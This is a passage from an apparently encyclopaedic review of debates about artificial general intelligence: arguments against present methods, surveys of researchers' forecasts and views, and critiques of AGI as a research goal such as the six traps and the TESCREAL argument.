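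Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human behaviour is tractable, and nobody has proved that it is. Van Rooij and colleagues have good grounds to object to calling AGI inevitable, since a company that promises success should have some reason to think its search will end in time. But they also claim that existing AIs can't meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is "not testing it critically enough". Yet language models predict the next word of a person's sentence far better than random choice would. These are short, easy situations, and the models may fail in longer ones, but that is a prediction about particular machines, and the proof does not support it.

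### The case against present methods

Many researchers hold a weaker view, that AGI is possible but today's methods will not produce it. No theorem could refute this view, but new systems can prove particular versions of it wrong.

Goldfeder and colleagues repeat an argument that LeCun has long defended. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on the ones before. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the chance that an answer of n steps is entirely right is (1 − e)ⁿ. At a 1% error rate, a 500-step answer would be entirely right less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can never correct them. Models of 2025 and 2026 check their work, abandon bad approaches and run tests, so the assumption no longer fits. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof that a computer had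 checked step by step, and a single uncorrected error would have invalidated that proof.

The complaint that neural networks can't learn from little data also no longer holds in its original form. For years, the best evidence for it was that language models failed Chollet's puzzles, but GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a near-perfect score on the third version. Joscha Bach's objection to how much models read remains unresolved, however, because models learn new games quickly only after extensive training.

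A related criticism is that models stop learning when their training ends. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, describes neural networks as static function approximators that cannot restructure themselves, and concludes that no amount of scale will turn them into AGI. Because of this limitation, models used to retain nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers now let models write notes and search them later, and agents use such notes in software projects that would take a person a day or more. But the network itself usually doesn't change, and it is unclear whether notes can replace the skill that a person gains on the job. Developers can also keep training a network while people use it. It is difficult to do this without damaging what the network has already learned, but that is an engineering problem rather than the limit on all neural networks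 that Bui takes it to be.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from the physical world. There is plenty of text about plumbing but little recorded data on what a plumber's hands feel, and Landgrebe and Smith claim that suitable data for practical intelligence could never exist. The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that robots using its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to them, though not reliably. This contradicts the extreme version of the sceptics' view, that a robot can work only in places it was trained in. LeCun and his co-authors want systems that learn a compact model of how the world behaves and plan with it, instead of predicting every word or pixel, and they may be right that robots need this.

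Whether AGI must be able to do manual work depends on the definition. A machine that could do everything else would meet Hassabis's definition, which requires only cognitive tasks, but it would fail Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

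## What do surveys show about researchers' views?

In recent surveys, most experts think machines will probably match or outperform people at intellectual work this century. But the dates they predict differ by decades, and most researchers who answered a question about priorities would not put the pursuit of AGI first. Accounts of these surveys often merge three separate questions: whether AGI is possible, whether it will come soon, and whether anyone should want it.

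### The early polls

AI researchers have polled one another about human-level machines since 1972, when Donald Michie questioned colleagues in Britain and the United States. In 2006 the organisers of a conference marking the Dartmouth project's fiftieth anniversary polled their audience. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned people at the 2009 AGI conference and published the answers in 2011. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in 2014. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled the Fellows of AAAI, who are among its most distinguished members.

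| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 computer scientists in or near the field | How many years until computers show intelligence at the adult human level? | Nearly all said 20, 50 or more than 50, in similar numbers |
| Dartmouth anniversary, 2006 | 123 people at the conference | When, at the earliest, will machines be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence? | Within 50 years: 19%. Later: 41%. Never: 41% |
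| Baum and the Goertzels, 2009 | 21 people at the AGI conference | When will AI pass third grade, pass the Turing test, do Nobel-quality research and surpass people? | Most expected human-level AI within decades |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people invited | By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person? | Medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 |
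| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 of 193 Fellows | When will we achieve superintelligence? | In 10–25 years: 7.5%. Later: 67.5%. Never: 25% |

The questions describe different machines, so the results do not form a trend. The 2006 wording resembles the Dartmouth conjecture and covers every aspect of human intelligence, which might include emotion or a sense of humour. A person could answer "never" to that question and still expect machines to do most jobs. Müller and Bostrom asked only about machines that could do most professions, and just 4% of their respondents said the chance of such machines existing would never reach 50%.

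The samples also differ, since everyone at the 2009 conference had already chosen to spend several days on AGI. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, participants gave dates with and without billions of dollars in extra funding. They doubted that the money would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches. The success of large language models, which companies built by spending heavily on one approach, is evidence against that judgement.

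In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences. It was 2050 among both the 100 most-cited AI authors and members of the Greek AI society. The response rate was 65% for the AGI group, 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek society, so the combined result gives extra weight to people who were already interested in AGI.

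Some respondents gave no date. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, which collects remarks from the same survey, quotes a researcher who studied intelligence to help people improve their own and had "no interest or opinion" about the questions. A median date leaves out such people, though their indifference is also a view about the field's aim.

Etzioni's poll is an early case of merging the question of when superintelligence will arrive with the question of whether it is a threat. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, he asked only when superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, would arrive. But he published the results under a headline saying the experts didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. Someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years could still be very worried about it.

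### Two dates for nearly the same thing

The best-known recent forecast dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they contacted people who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%).

Researchers surveyed for "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" were asked about the same prospect in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while "full automation of labor" exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, participants were to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider what would be feasible rather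 than what employers would adopt. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, based on 1,714 people's answers, and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, based on 774.

These dates are the years in which the average probability reached 50%, not medians in the usual sense. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. If three people gave probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% for 2047, the average would be 50%, though only one of them thought the odds were even.

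Full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also take over every occupation. Yet the combined forecast puts full automation 69 years later. The group's 2016 and 2022 surveys also produced gaps of more than sixty years, so the result is not peculiar to one sample.

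Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, participants had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. The second difference seems the more likely explanation. A disruption to science would have to be probable and very long to add 69 years, but people who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will give a later date than people thinking about tasks in general.

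The method of combining answers also magnifies the gap, because a small difference in confidence shifts the date further when people expect slower change. For high-level machine intelligence, the average probability rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. For full automation, it rose from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a point a year. At those rates, if everyone became five points less confident, the 50% date would be two and a half years later for high-level machine intelligence and ten years later for full automation.

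An even smaller change of wording had a large effect. Half the participants gave the years in which they thought the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would exist within a set number of years, such as ten or twenty. The first group's forecast reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34, although both had read the same definition.

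Grace and colleagues accept that effects of this size make any single date a poor guide. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative, because any bias from the wording should be similar each time.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

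Both dates became much earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but participants from the two conferences in the earlier survey answered much as the other participants did. Researchers evidently changed their minds, even if they had no settled belief in either 2047 or 2116.

### Who replies

The response rate was 15%, so the people who replied might differ from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues checked this using public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to reply. The shortage of people from industry matters most for a survey about AGI, because many of them work for the companies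 trying to build it.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the sample may have overrepresented researchers who were alarmed about AI. It cited the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell, who objected that many respondents were junior and that the survey left out venues for ethics research. Neither citations nor years in the field significantly affected the dates respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence. However, those comparisons used groups of only about 35 to 65 people, so they could have missed a moderate difference. They also do not cover researchers who publish only at ethics conferences.

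Place of study made a clearer difference. Participants with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, so a poll's forecast can change with the mix of countries where respondents studied, even if nobody changes their mind.

Only 7.6% of participants said they had thought a great deal about when such machines would arrive, so enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the survey. But most participants were estimating a date they had not thought about at length, which may be why the wording affected their answers so much. Grace and colleagues point out that being an expert in building AI systems does not make someone an expert in forecasting.

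### What AAAI's respondents thought of scaling

For its 2025 report on the future of research, AAAI surveyed its community between the summer of 2024 and the following spring and received 475 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were mainly academics, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. More than half were in North America. Their answers about AGI were as follows:

- 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.
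- 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% chose the direct pursuit.
- 82% thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private organisations developed it.
- 70% opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place.

Journalists and commentators drew very different conclusions from these figures. Salvaggio's *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) used the first figure to argue that policymakers should stop planning around AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* presented it as a judgment on the industry's spending. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) presented the same survey as encouraging.

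Salvaggio's title goes beyond the evidence, because the survey question was about whether scaling would be enough, not when AGI would arrive. A researcher might doubt that scaling is enough, for reasons such as the lack of continual learning, and still expect someone to find the missing idea within two years. Another might think that scaling will work, but that building the necessary power stations will take thirty years.

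It is also hard to tell whether later events have proved the 76% wrong. The models of late 2026 are much more capable than those the respondents knew, but developers have changed how models are trained as well as how large they are. Whether the new models count as scaled-up versions of the approaches that were current in 2024 depends on what each respondent meant by "current".

Many respondents to the survey also seem to have thought that AI lacked symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that these techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at a human level. Language models have since become strong reasoners with a much smaller share of symbolic techniques, though they do use symbolic tools such as programs that check proofs.

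Doubts about scaling were common before ChatGPT too, and researchers underestimated how common. In a 2022 poll of 327 computational linguists, 17% agreed that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree.

The question behind the 77% figure offered a lopsided choice. Almost nobody would favour an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and a person can want both an acceptable balance and AGI. The answers are good evidence that most respondents don't think AGI should override other considerations, but not that they oppose building it. The majority against halting research fits this reading, although RTInsights reports that it included people who thought a halt would be unenforceable. Some of them might have supported one that could work.

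Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about. For example, only 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies), and AAAI cautioned that this group was self-selected. The percentages on AGI probably also come from fewer than 475 people, with more than the usual interest in the subject.

### Is AGI "inevitable"?

The largest of these surveys, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), did not include a question about dates. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take part. The team analysed 4,260 responses, three-quarters of them from people in universities or research organisations. One question asked for their reaction to the statement that AGI is inevitable. Just over half of the respondents (51%) agreed with it,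 24% disagreed and the other 25% chose neither.

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined, so respondents may have had different machines in mind. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the question also had no timeline. Someone who expects AGI next year and someone who expects it in three hundred years could both agree with the statement.

"Inevitable" is also a much stronger word than "possible". A researcher who thinks engineers could build AGI, but governments might ban it or investors might lose patience, should disagree with the statement. So the 24% who disagreed may not all think AGI is impossible. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research", which describes about half of the respondents.

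O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3% of the people they invited. They did not pay participants, and they acknowledge that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

The UCL survey paper criticises Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and argues that asking for predictions hides uncertainty and disagreement. The first criticism is reasonable given the 69-year gap. The second is less convincing, because each of Grace's participants gave a range of dates with probabilities, which reveals more about uncertainty than agreeing or disagreeing with an undefined statement does. The UCL survey's strength is that it connects beliefs about AGI with other attitudes. For example,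 10% of those who did not think AGI inevitable named hype as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who did.

### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records of predicting events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

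1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then gave the year they expected this, assuming it happened. The experts' median probability was 80% and their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same median probability and a median year of 2047.

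News reports can easily drop the assumption and say that experts expect AGI by 2050. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 assuming a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This estimate is rough because the median probability and the median year may come from different people, but it is several years later than the headline date.

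The date is also the year in which a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be years after the system is built, given how much people dispute whether current models qualify. The milestone is demanding, since a system that outperformed 90% of lawyers, programmers and accountants but not 90% of air traffic controllers would not meet it. A footnote in the Institute's summary of the results describes the milestone differently, as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher level of performance over a less strictly defined range of work.

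Forecasters who answer an easier question give earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, the median date for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. To qualify, a system must pass a set of tests, including a long Turing test, but it need not outperform professionals in every occupation. The difference from the Institute's result probably comes partly from the participants and partly from the definition, and separating the two would require asking the same people both questions.

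### How quickly the answers age

Some of these forecasts were out of date within months. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR, the organisation that runs this test, reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel had expected that much progress to take most of the year.

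In 2023, Grace asked participants when AI would be able to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics without further human input. They expected this about twenty years later than a bestselling novel written by AI. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported that month. Participants who were so wrong about mathematics could be wrong about the date of AGI by a similar amount, though progress in mathematics may also have been unusually fast because computers can check proofs. Participants also expected wiring a new house to be among the later milestones, and robots have not made comparable progress there.

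The UCL survey of 2024 and AAAI's survey, which ended in early 2025, also came before the most capable current models, so their results on whether scaling will work or whether AGI is inevitable are evidence of what researchers thought then. The forecast dates in Grace's surveys moved after ChatGPT, which suggests that many researchers would answer differently now.

### Possible, soon or desirable

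None of the recent surveys asked only whether AGI is possible. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 80%, but the remaining 20% includes the possibilities that engineers succeed after 2100, that governments prevent the attempt, or that the panel never agrees that a system has met the definition. The large share of respondents who answered "never" in 2006 suggests that outright disbelief used to be more common, but that question was much broader.

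The surveys support a range of dates for AGI more than a single date. Many researchers gave substantial probability to human-level machines within a few decades, while others expected to wait a century or longer, and averages hide this disagreement. A policymaker who plans for 2050 because the median expert chose it would be ignoring that the same expert, assuming AGI arrives this century, gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039.

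Researchers divide differently on whether AGI is desirable. In Grace's survey, 68% of participants thought that high-level machine intelligence, assuming it would exist some day, was more likely to have good long-run outcomes for humanity than bad ones. Yet 58% saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Many must have given both answers, since the two percentages add up to more than 100%.

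Researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was the choice of 35%, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress. Tech Brew reported that 29% of respondents in the UCL survey agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and about four in ten disagreed. Both questions were about AI in general, so a person could favour rapid progress in medical AI and still oppose a race to AGI.

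Researchers who believe AGI is coming don't all welcome it. In the UCL survey, those who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or the difficulty of controlling AI as their greatest worry, though only 5% did, compared with 1% of the others.

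## Should AGI be the goal of AI research?

Advocates of AGI argue that a field needs one large question to unite it, and that a machine with general intelligence would speed up science and economic growth. Some opponents think AGI is too vague to guide research, or that the term mostly benefits the people who promote it. Others take the goal seriously and fear that researchers will reach it.

### One large question

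In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel argued that mainstream AI had lost much by turning to narrow problems. They accepted that the turn had produced useful applications, and that many colleagues thought it had made the field more rigorous. But they saw no clear progress toward a general system, because specialists had built parts that nobody knew how to fit together.

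A researcher who works only on recognising objects can ignore memory, but one who treats intelligence as a single problem has to decide from the start how recognition, memory and action will exchange information. Itamar Arel, a contributor to the book, proposed designing a system's perception and action components together and having both learn from rewards. Wang and Goertzel also gave AGI the scientific purpose of understanding general intelligence, which could justify the research even if it produced no useful machine. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng expressed a similar ambition in *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, where he called AGI "one of the grandest challenges of our time".

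Wang and Goertzel conceded that even the book's contributors, who supported work on the shared question, still had not agreed on a precise objective or a method.

### Cures and growth

Companies put more weight on what AGI would do for everyone else. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that AI could cure all diseases within five to ten years, according to *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), which rejects the claim. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the world economy and help people discover new scientific knowledge. It wanted AGI to be "an amplifier of humanity" but also admitted that there were "massive risks" (*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025).

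*Against racing to AGI* (2025) summarises the reasoning behind these hopes: AGI would automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems working together could greatly speed up technological progress. If a machine could do a scientist's work, its owners could copy it and make a scarce kind of labour plentiful. The investor Marc Andreessen made the case in moral terms in 2023, arguing that AI could prevent many common causes of death, so anyone who slows it down is responsible for deaths it would have prevented.

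Many of these benefits might not require AGI. DeepMind classifies its best-known contribution to biology, the protein program AlphaFold, as narrow. The case for a general system is stronger when a problem crosses many fields, or when nobody can tell in advance which skills it will need. Finding a new drug, for example, takes chemistry, biology, knowledge of the literature and trial design, and a person now has to carry the results from one specialised tool to the next. Even with a general system, patients would still have to take the drug for months or years before anyone knew whether it worked.

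Greater intelligence may also not be enough to solve problems such as world hunger and climate change. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, points out that these problems don't persist simply because people lack the ability to solve them. Solving them also requires people with conflicting interests to cooperate. For example, a machine might propose a better treaty, but governments would still have to sign it.

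### Do general methods win?

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision tried to program in what experts knew. This helped at first, but search and learning eventually did better because they could use ever cheaper computing power. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, started with the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and by playing against itself it learned to beat a leading specialised program in each.

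AlphaZero also shows a gap in Sutton's argument when people use it to defend AGI. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, so a general method produced three narrow players. Sutton's lesson is a good reason to prefer general methods, but a researcher could accept it without trying to build a general machine.

Language models have made AI somewhat more general, since a single model can now translate, summarise and write programs, which used to require separate systems. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) doubts that scale alone will lead to AGI but calls scale "triumphant" at covering many tasks. He adds that a specialised system still achieves more per unit of computing when a task is narrow, stable and well understood.

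Some people who share this aim also criticize it. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, has described AI's "ultimate goal" as a general-purpose method that works on all types of problem and assumes very little. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes this description and discusses why Russell thinks such a machine could be dangerous.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the fullest argument against making AGI the goal of AI research in a 2025 position paper presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They identify six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

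The first is the *illusion of consensus*: people use the same word and wrongly assume they want the same thing. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told President Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. Hendrix (2025) interviewed three of the paper's authors for *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, and one of them, Margaret Mitchell, wondered what listeners thought Son meant. Listeners who had OpenAI's charter in mind would have expected machines that outperform people at most paid work, while those who had read François Chollet would have expected a system that learns quickly, which might not replace anybody.

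*Supercharging bad science* is the trap of testing vague ideas with loose experiments. In a 2022 paper, researchers treated a model's ability to connect particular objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". The ability may have been real, but they had not tested whether it had much to do with human imagination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that researchers present exploratory findings as confirmation of a hypothesis. A team that tries a model on twenty tests and finds improvement on three has found something to investigate, but it hasn't confirmed a prediction. If its hypothesis is that the model is "a step toward AGI", almost any three improvements will seem to support it.

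Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term *presuming value-neutrality* for treating a choice about what matters as a technical one. Their example is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for universal intelligence. They compare "intelligence" to "health", a word that both describes a body's condition and approves of it. The example is a little harsh, because the formula contains no claim that anyone should build a machine with a high score. But a company that treats a higher score as an improvement is judging what is worth having.

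A *goal lottery* occurs when luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt a goal that lacks enough merit of its own. In the 2010s, the availability of chips that do many calculations in parallel helped revive neural networks, which happened to suit those chips and which most researchers had neglected for decades. Benchmarks can work similarly, because a top score brings a researcher money and reputation even if it predicts little about how a system will perform in use. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider OpenAI's economic definition of AGI a goal lottery, because it measures success by market value.

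*Generality debt* takes its name from technical debt, programmers' term for postponed work that takes more effort later. Mitchell explained that developers train a model on newspapers, blogs, fan fiction and pictures of cats, rather than on data chosen for a purpose, and then call the result "general". If a hospital adopts the model, nobody can reliably predict how it will behave there, and the hospital has to do the testing that the developers postponed.

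The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, leaves communities, whole disciplines and poorly funded researchers out of decisions about goals. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report that such errors were still occurring more than eight years later. They argue that pursuing AGI makes exclusion worse because a system that supposedly knows every subject seems to need no help from experts in any of them. Pursuing AGI also directs research toward very large models, which few universities can afford to train.

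Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations:

- **Specificity:** Researchers should describe their scientific, engineering and social goals precisely enough for others to judge them. Mitchell once worked for a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people, and a developer can check whether a device does that.
- **Pluralism:** The field should pursue many goals by many routes, and spread computing power among them more evenly.
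- **Inclusion:** Users, people affected by the research, workers who label data and experts from other disciplines should help to set the goals.

If researchers still want one overarching goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings.

### Which traps depend on AGI?

Most of the traps would exist without AGI. Borhane Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science occurs independently of AGI, and that AGI's vagueness only makes them worse. The paper's other examples support this. Researchers argue about the meaning of "privacy" and "fairness" as well as "AGI". Google's photo software was a narrow system. While most researchers neglected neural networks, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which were also narrow.

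Generality debt, which builds up when a developer puts off decisions by appealing to generality, is the clearest exception because it can arise only if the system is supposed to be general. The concentration of computing power is a partial exception because the companies that pursue AGI have chosen an expensive way to do it, though they might have built equally large models to sell chatbots.

AGI plausibly aggravates the remaining traps. "General" and "intelligence" both sound good for almost any purpose, so a promoter can attach almost any hope to them. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support this with examples, not with a comparison. One could match papers that present a result as progress toward AGI with papers that report similar results in plainer terms, and check which contain more unsupported claims. Without such a comparison, it is hard to say how much of the bad science would disappear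 if researchers dropped the term.

Advocates can also answer that AGI needs better definitions, and some have tried to provide them. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* drew on developmental psychology and proposed seven scenarios as milestones toward AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that the DeepMind grid arguably avoids the illusion of consensus, and they don't rule out that someone could avoid the other traps while keeping AGI as a goal.

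They give two main reasons for rejecting the goal anyway. The first is that people adopt AGI because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with pluralism. This counts against making AGI the field's main goal, but a laboratory could still pursue it as one goal among many. That position would suit many of the 77% in AAAI's survey who did not put AGI first. The second reason is that the word has acquired a cultural meaning that no careful definition can remove. OpenAI's experience supports this, since it published an exact-sounding definition in 2018 but its leaders kept using the word in other ways.

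### Would many goals work better?

Specific goals would help most with the illusion of consensus and generality debt. A hospital that asks for a program to find fractures on X-rays, with a stated error rate, has told the developer what to build and how to test it. Specific goals would help less with the goal lottery, because chasing benchmark scores is mainly a problem with specific goals. Lowering the word error rate in speech recognition was a very specific goal, and researchers could still make progress on it in ways that made little difference to users.

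The substitute goal of benefiting human beings has the same defect as AGI. Nearly everyone supports it, but people disagree about which benefits matter and who should receive them, and OpenAI already claims to be pursuing it by building AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would settle such disagreements through democratic procedures in which the people affected can question decisions and hold developers to account. That is a reasonable answer, but the procedure would then determine what researchers pursue, and the goal would add little. A public body could use the same procedure to decide whether to fund AGI.

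For decades, the field had something close to pluralism, with most researchers working on separate, measurable problems. They made steady progress on many of them, but Wang and Goertzel complained that the resulting parts were unconnected. Narrow and general goals both later contributed to language models. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, and tested it mainly on translation. OpenAI, which wanted AGI, trained much larger versions on all kinds of text. This history suggests that a field benefits from having some researchers pursue general abilities while many others work on narrower problems.

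### Whose interests does the term serve?

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender object more to how people use the term "AGI" than to the research itself. They argue that people define AGI to suit themselves, and that promising it helps executives raise investment and public money while avoiding responsibility for present problems. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, has said that people needn't worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. Sam Altman has suggested that everyone might one day own a share of an AGI's computing power, a "universal basic compute", which Hanna and Bender regard as a poor substitute for meeting people's needs.

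They also connect the promise of AGI to policy. It helped to justify both Stargate, the data-centre project that Son was promoting at the White House, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The ban is weaker evidence of influence than it first seemed, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July.

This is a good reason to distrust a company's account of what AGI will do, and the reported $100 billion profit test shows how far a company can shape the definition to suit its own interests. But people can profit from promoting a goal that is also worthwhile, as drug companies do when they look for cures. Hanna and Bender's conclusion also depends on their claims that AGI is not imminent and that a chatbot is good only at predicting words. They doubted that such a program could do science on its own, though AI's later results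 in mathematics count against this view.

### The TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres asked in a 2024 paper why so many people want to build AGI at all. They traced the aim to seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym TESCREAL:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings.
- Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind.
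- Singularitarians expect superhuman machines fairly soon.
- Rationalists belong to a community that tries to reason better.
- Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good.
- Longtermists give great weight to the distant future.

According to Jaiswal's summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres used the movements' own writings, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics (the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children). They found that the movements share ancestry and members, believe in a coming paradise or apocalypse, hold discriminatory attitudes that include a preoccupation with IQ, and have great influence through wealthy supporters. The movements' ancestry includes the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society.

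The evidence of personal connections is fairly strong. Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, two of the wealthy supporters Gebru and Torres name, were early investors in DeepMind. These movements clearly helped to revive the goal of AGI in the 2000s and to fund it.

The ideologies explain less about where the aim came from. Alan Turing and Herbert Simon stated it long before most of the seven movements existed, and Meta said it adopted the aim for the sake of its products. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race. Even if they are right, a goal can have disreputable origins and still be a good one. Statistics has some of the same origins, since Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the idea of correlation.

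In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym picks out assumptions that outsiders may miss, but denies that it names one ideology. Andreessen and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect AI to shape the whole future, yet Andreessen wants to build it as fast as possible and Yudkowsky wants to stop. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in colonising space. Brennan also argues that Torres and longtermists mainly disagree about facts, since anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within thirty years would prioritise that risk without needing an unusual philosophy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) similarly distinguishes AI safety as a general concept from particular versions of it, and holds that the TESCREAL criticism applies to only one version.

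Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, which doesn't depend on the history of the ideas behind AGI. Engineers test a product for its intended uses. If a company advertises a system for every use, nobody can draw up a complete list of tests, so nobody can show that the system is safe. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with a defined scope instead.

A defender could reply that people also have general intelligence, and that hospitals and airlines test them for one job at a time. Regulators could likewise approve a general model for particular uses. This would answer much of the objection, although a model that passes an exam meant for doctors may still fail in ways that no doctor would.

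### Too early?

Boris Kriuk doesn't object to AGI as a distant aim, but he thinks researchers should first build what he calls artificial adaptive intelligence: systems that adjust themselves to a new task without a person choosing their settings. Yann LeCun and his co-authors use a similar name, "superhuman adaptable intelligence," for a different proposal, which is about how quickly a system learns skills.

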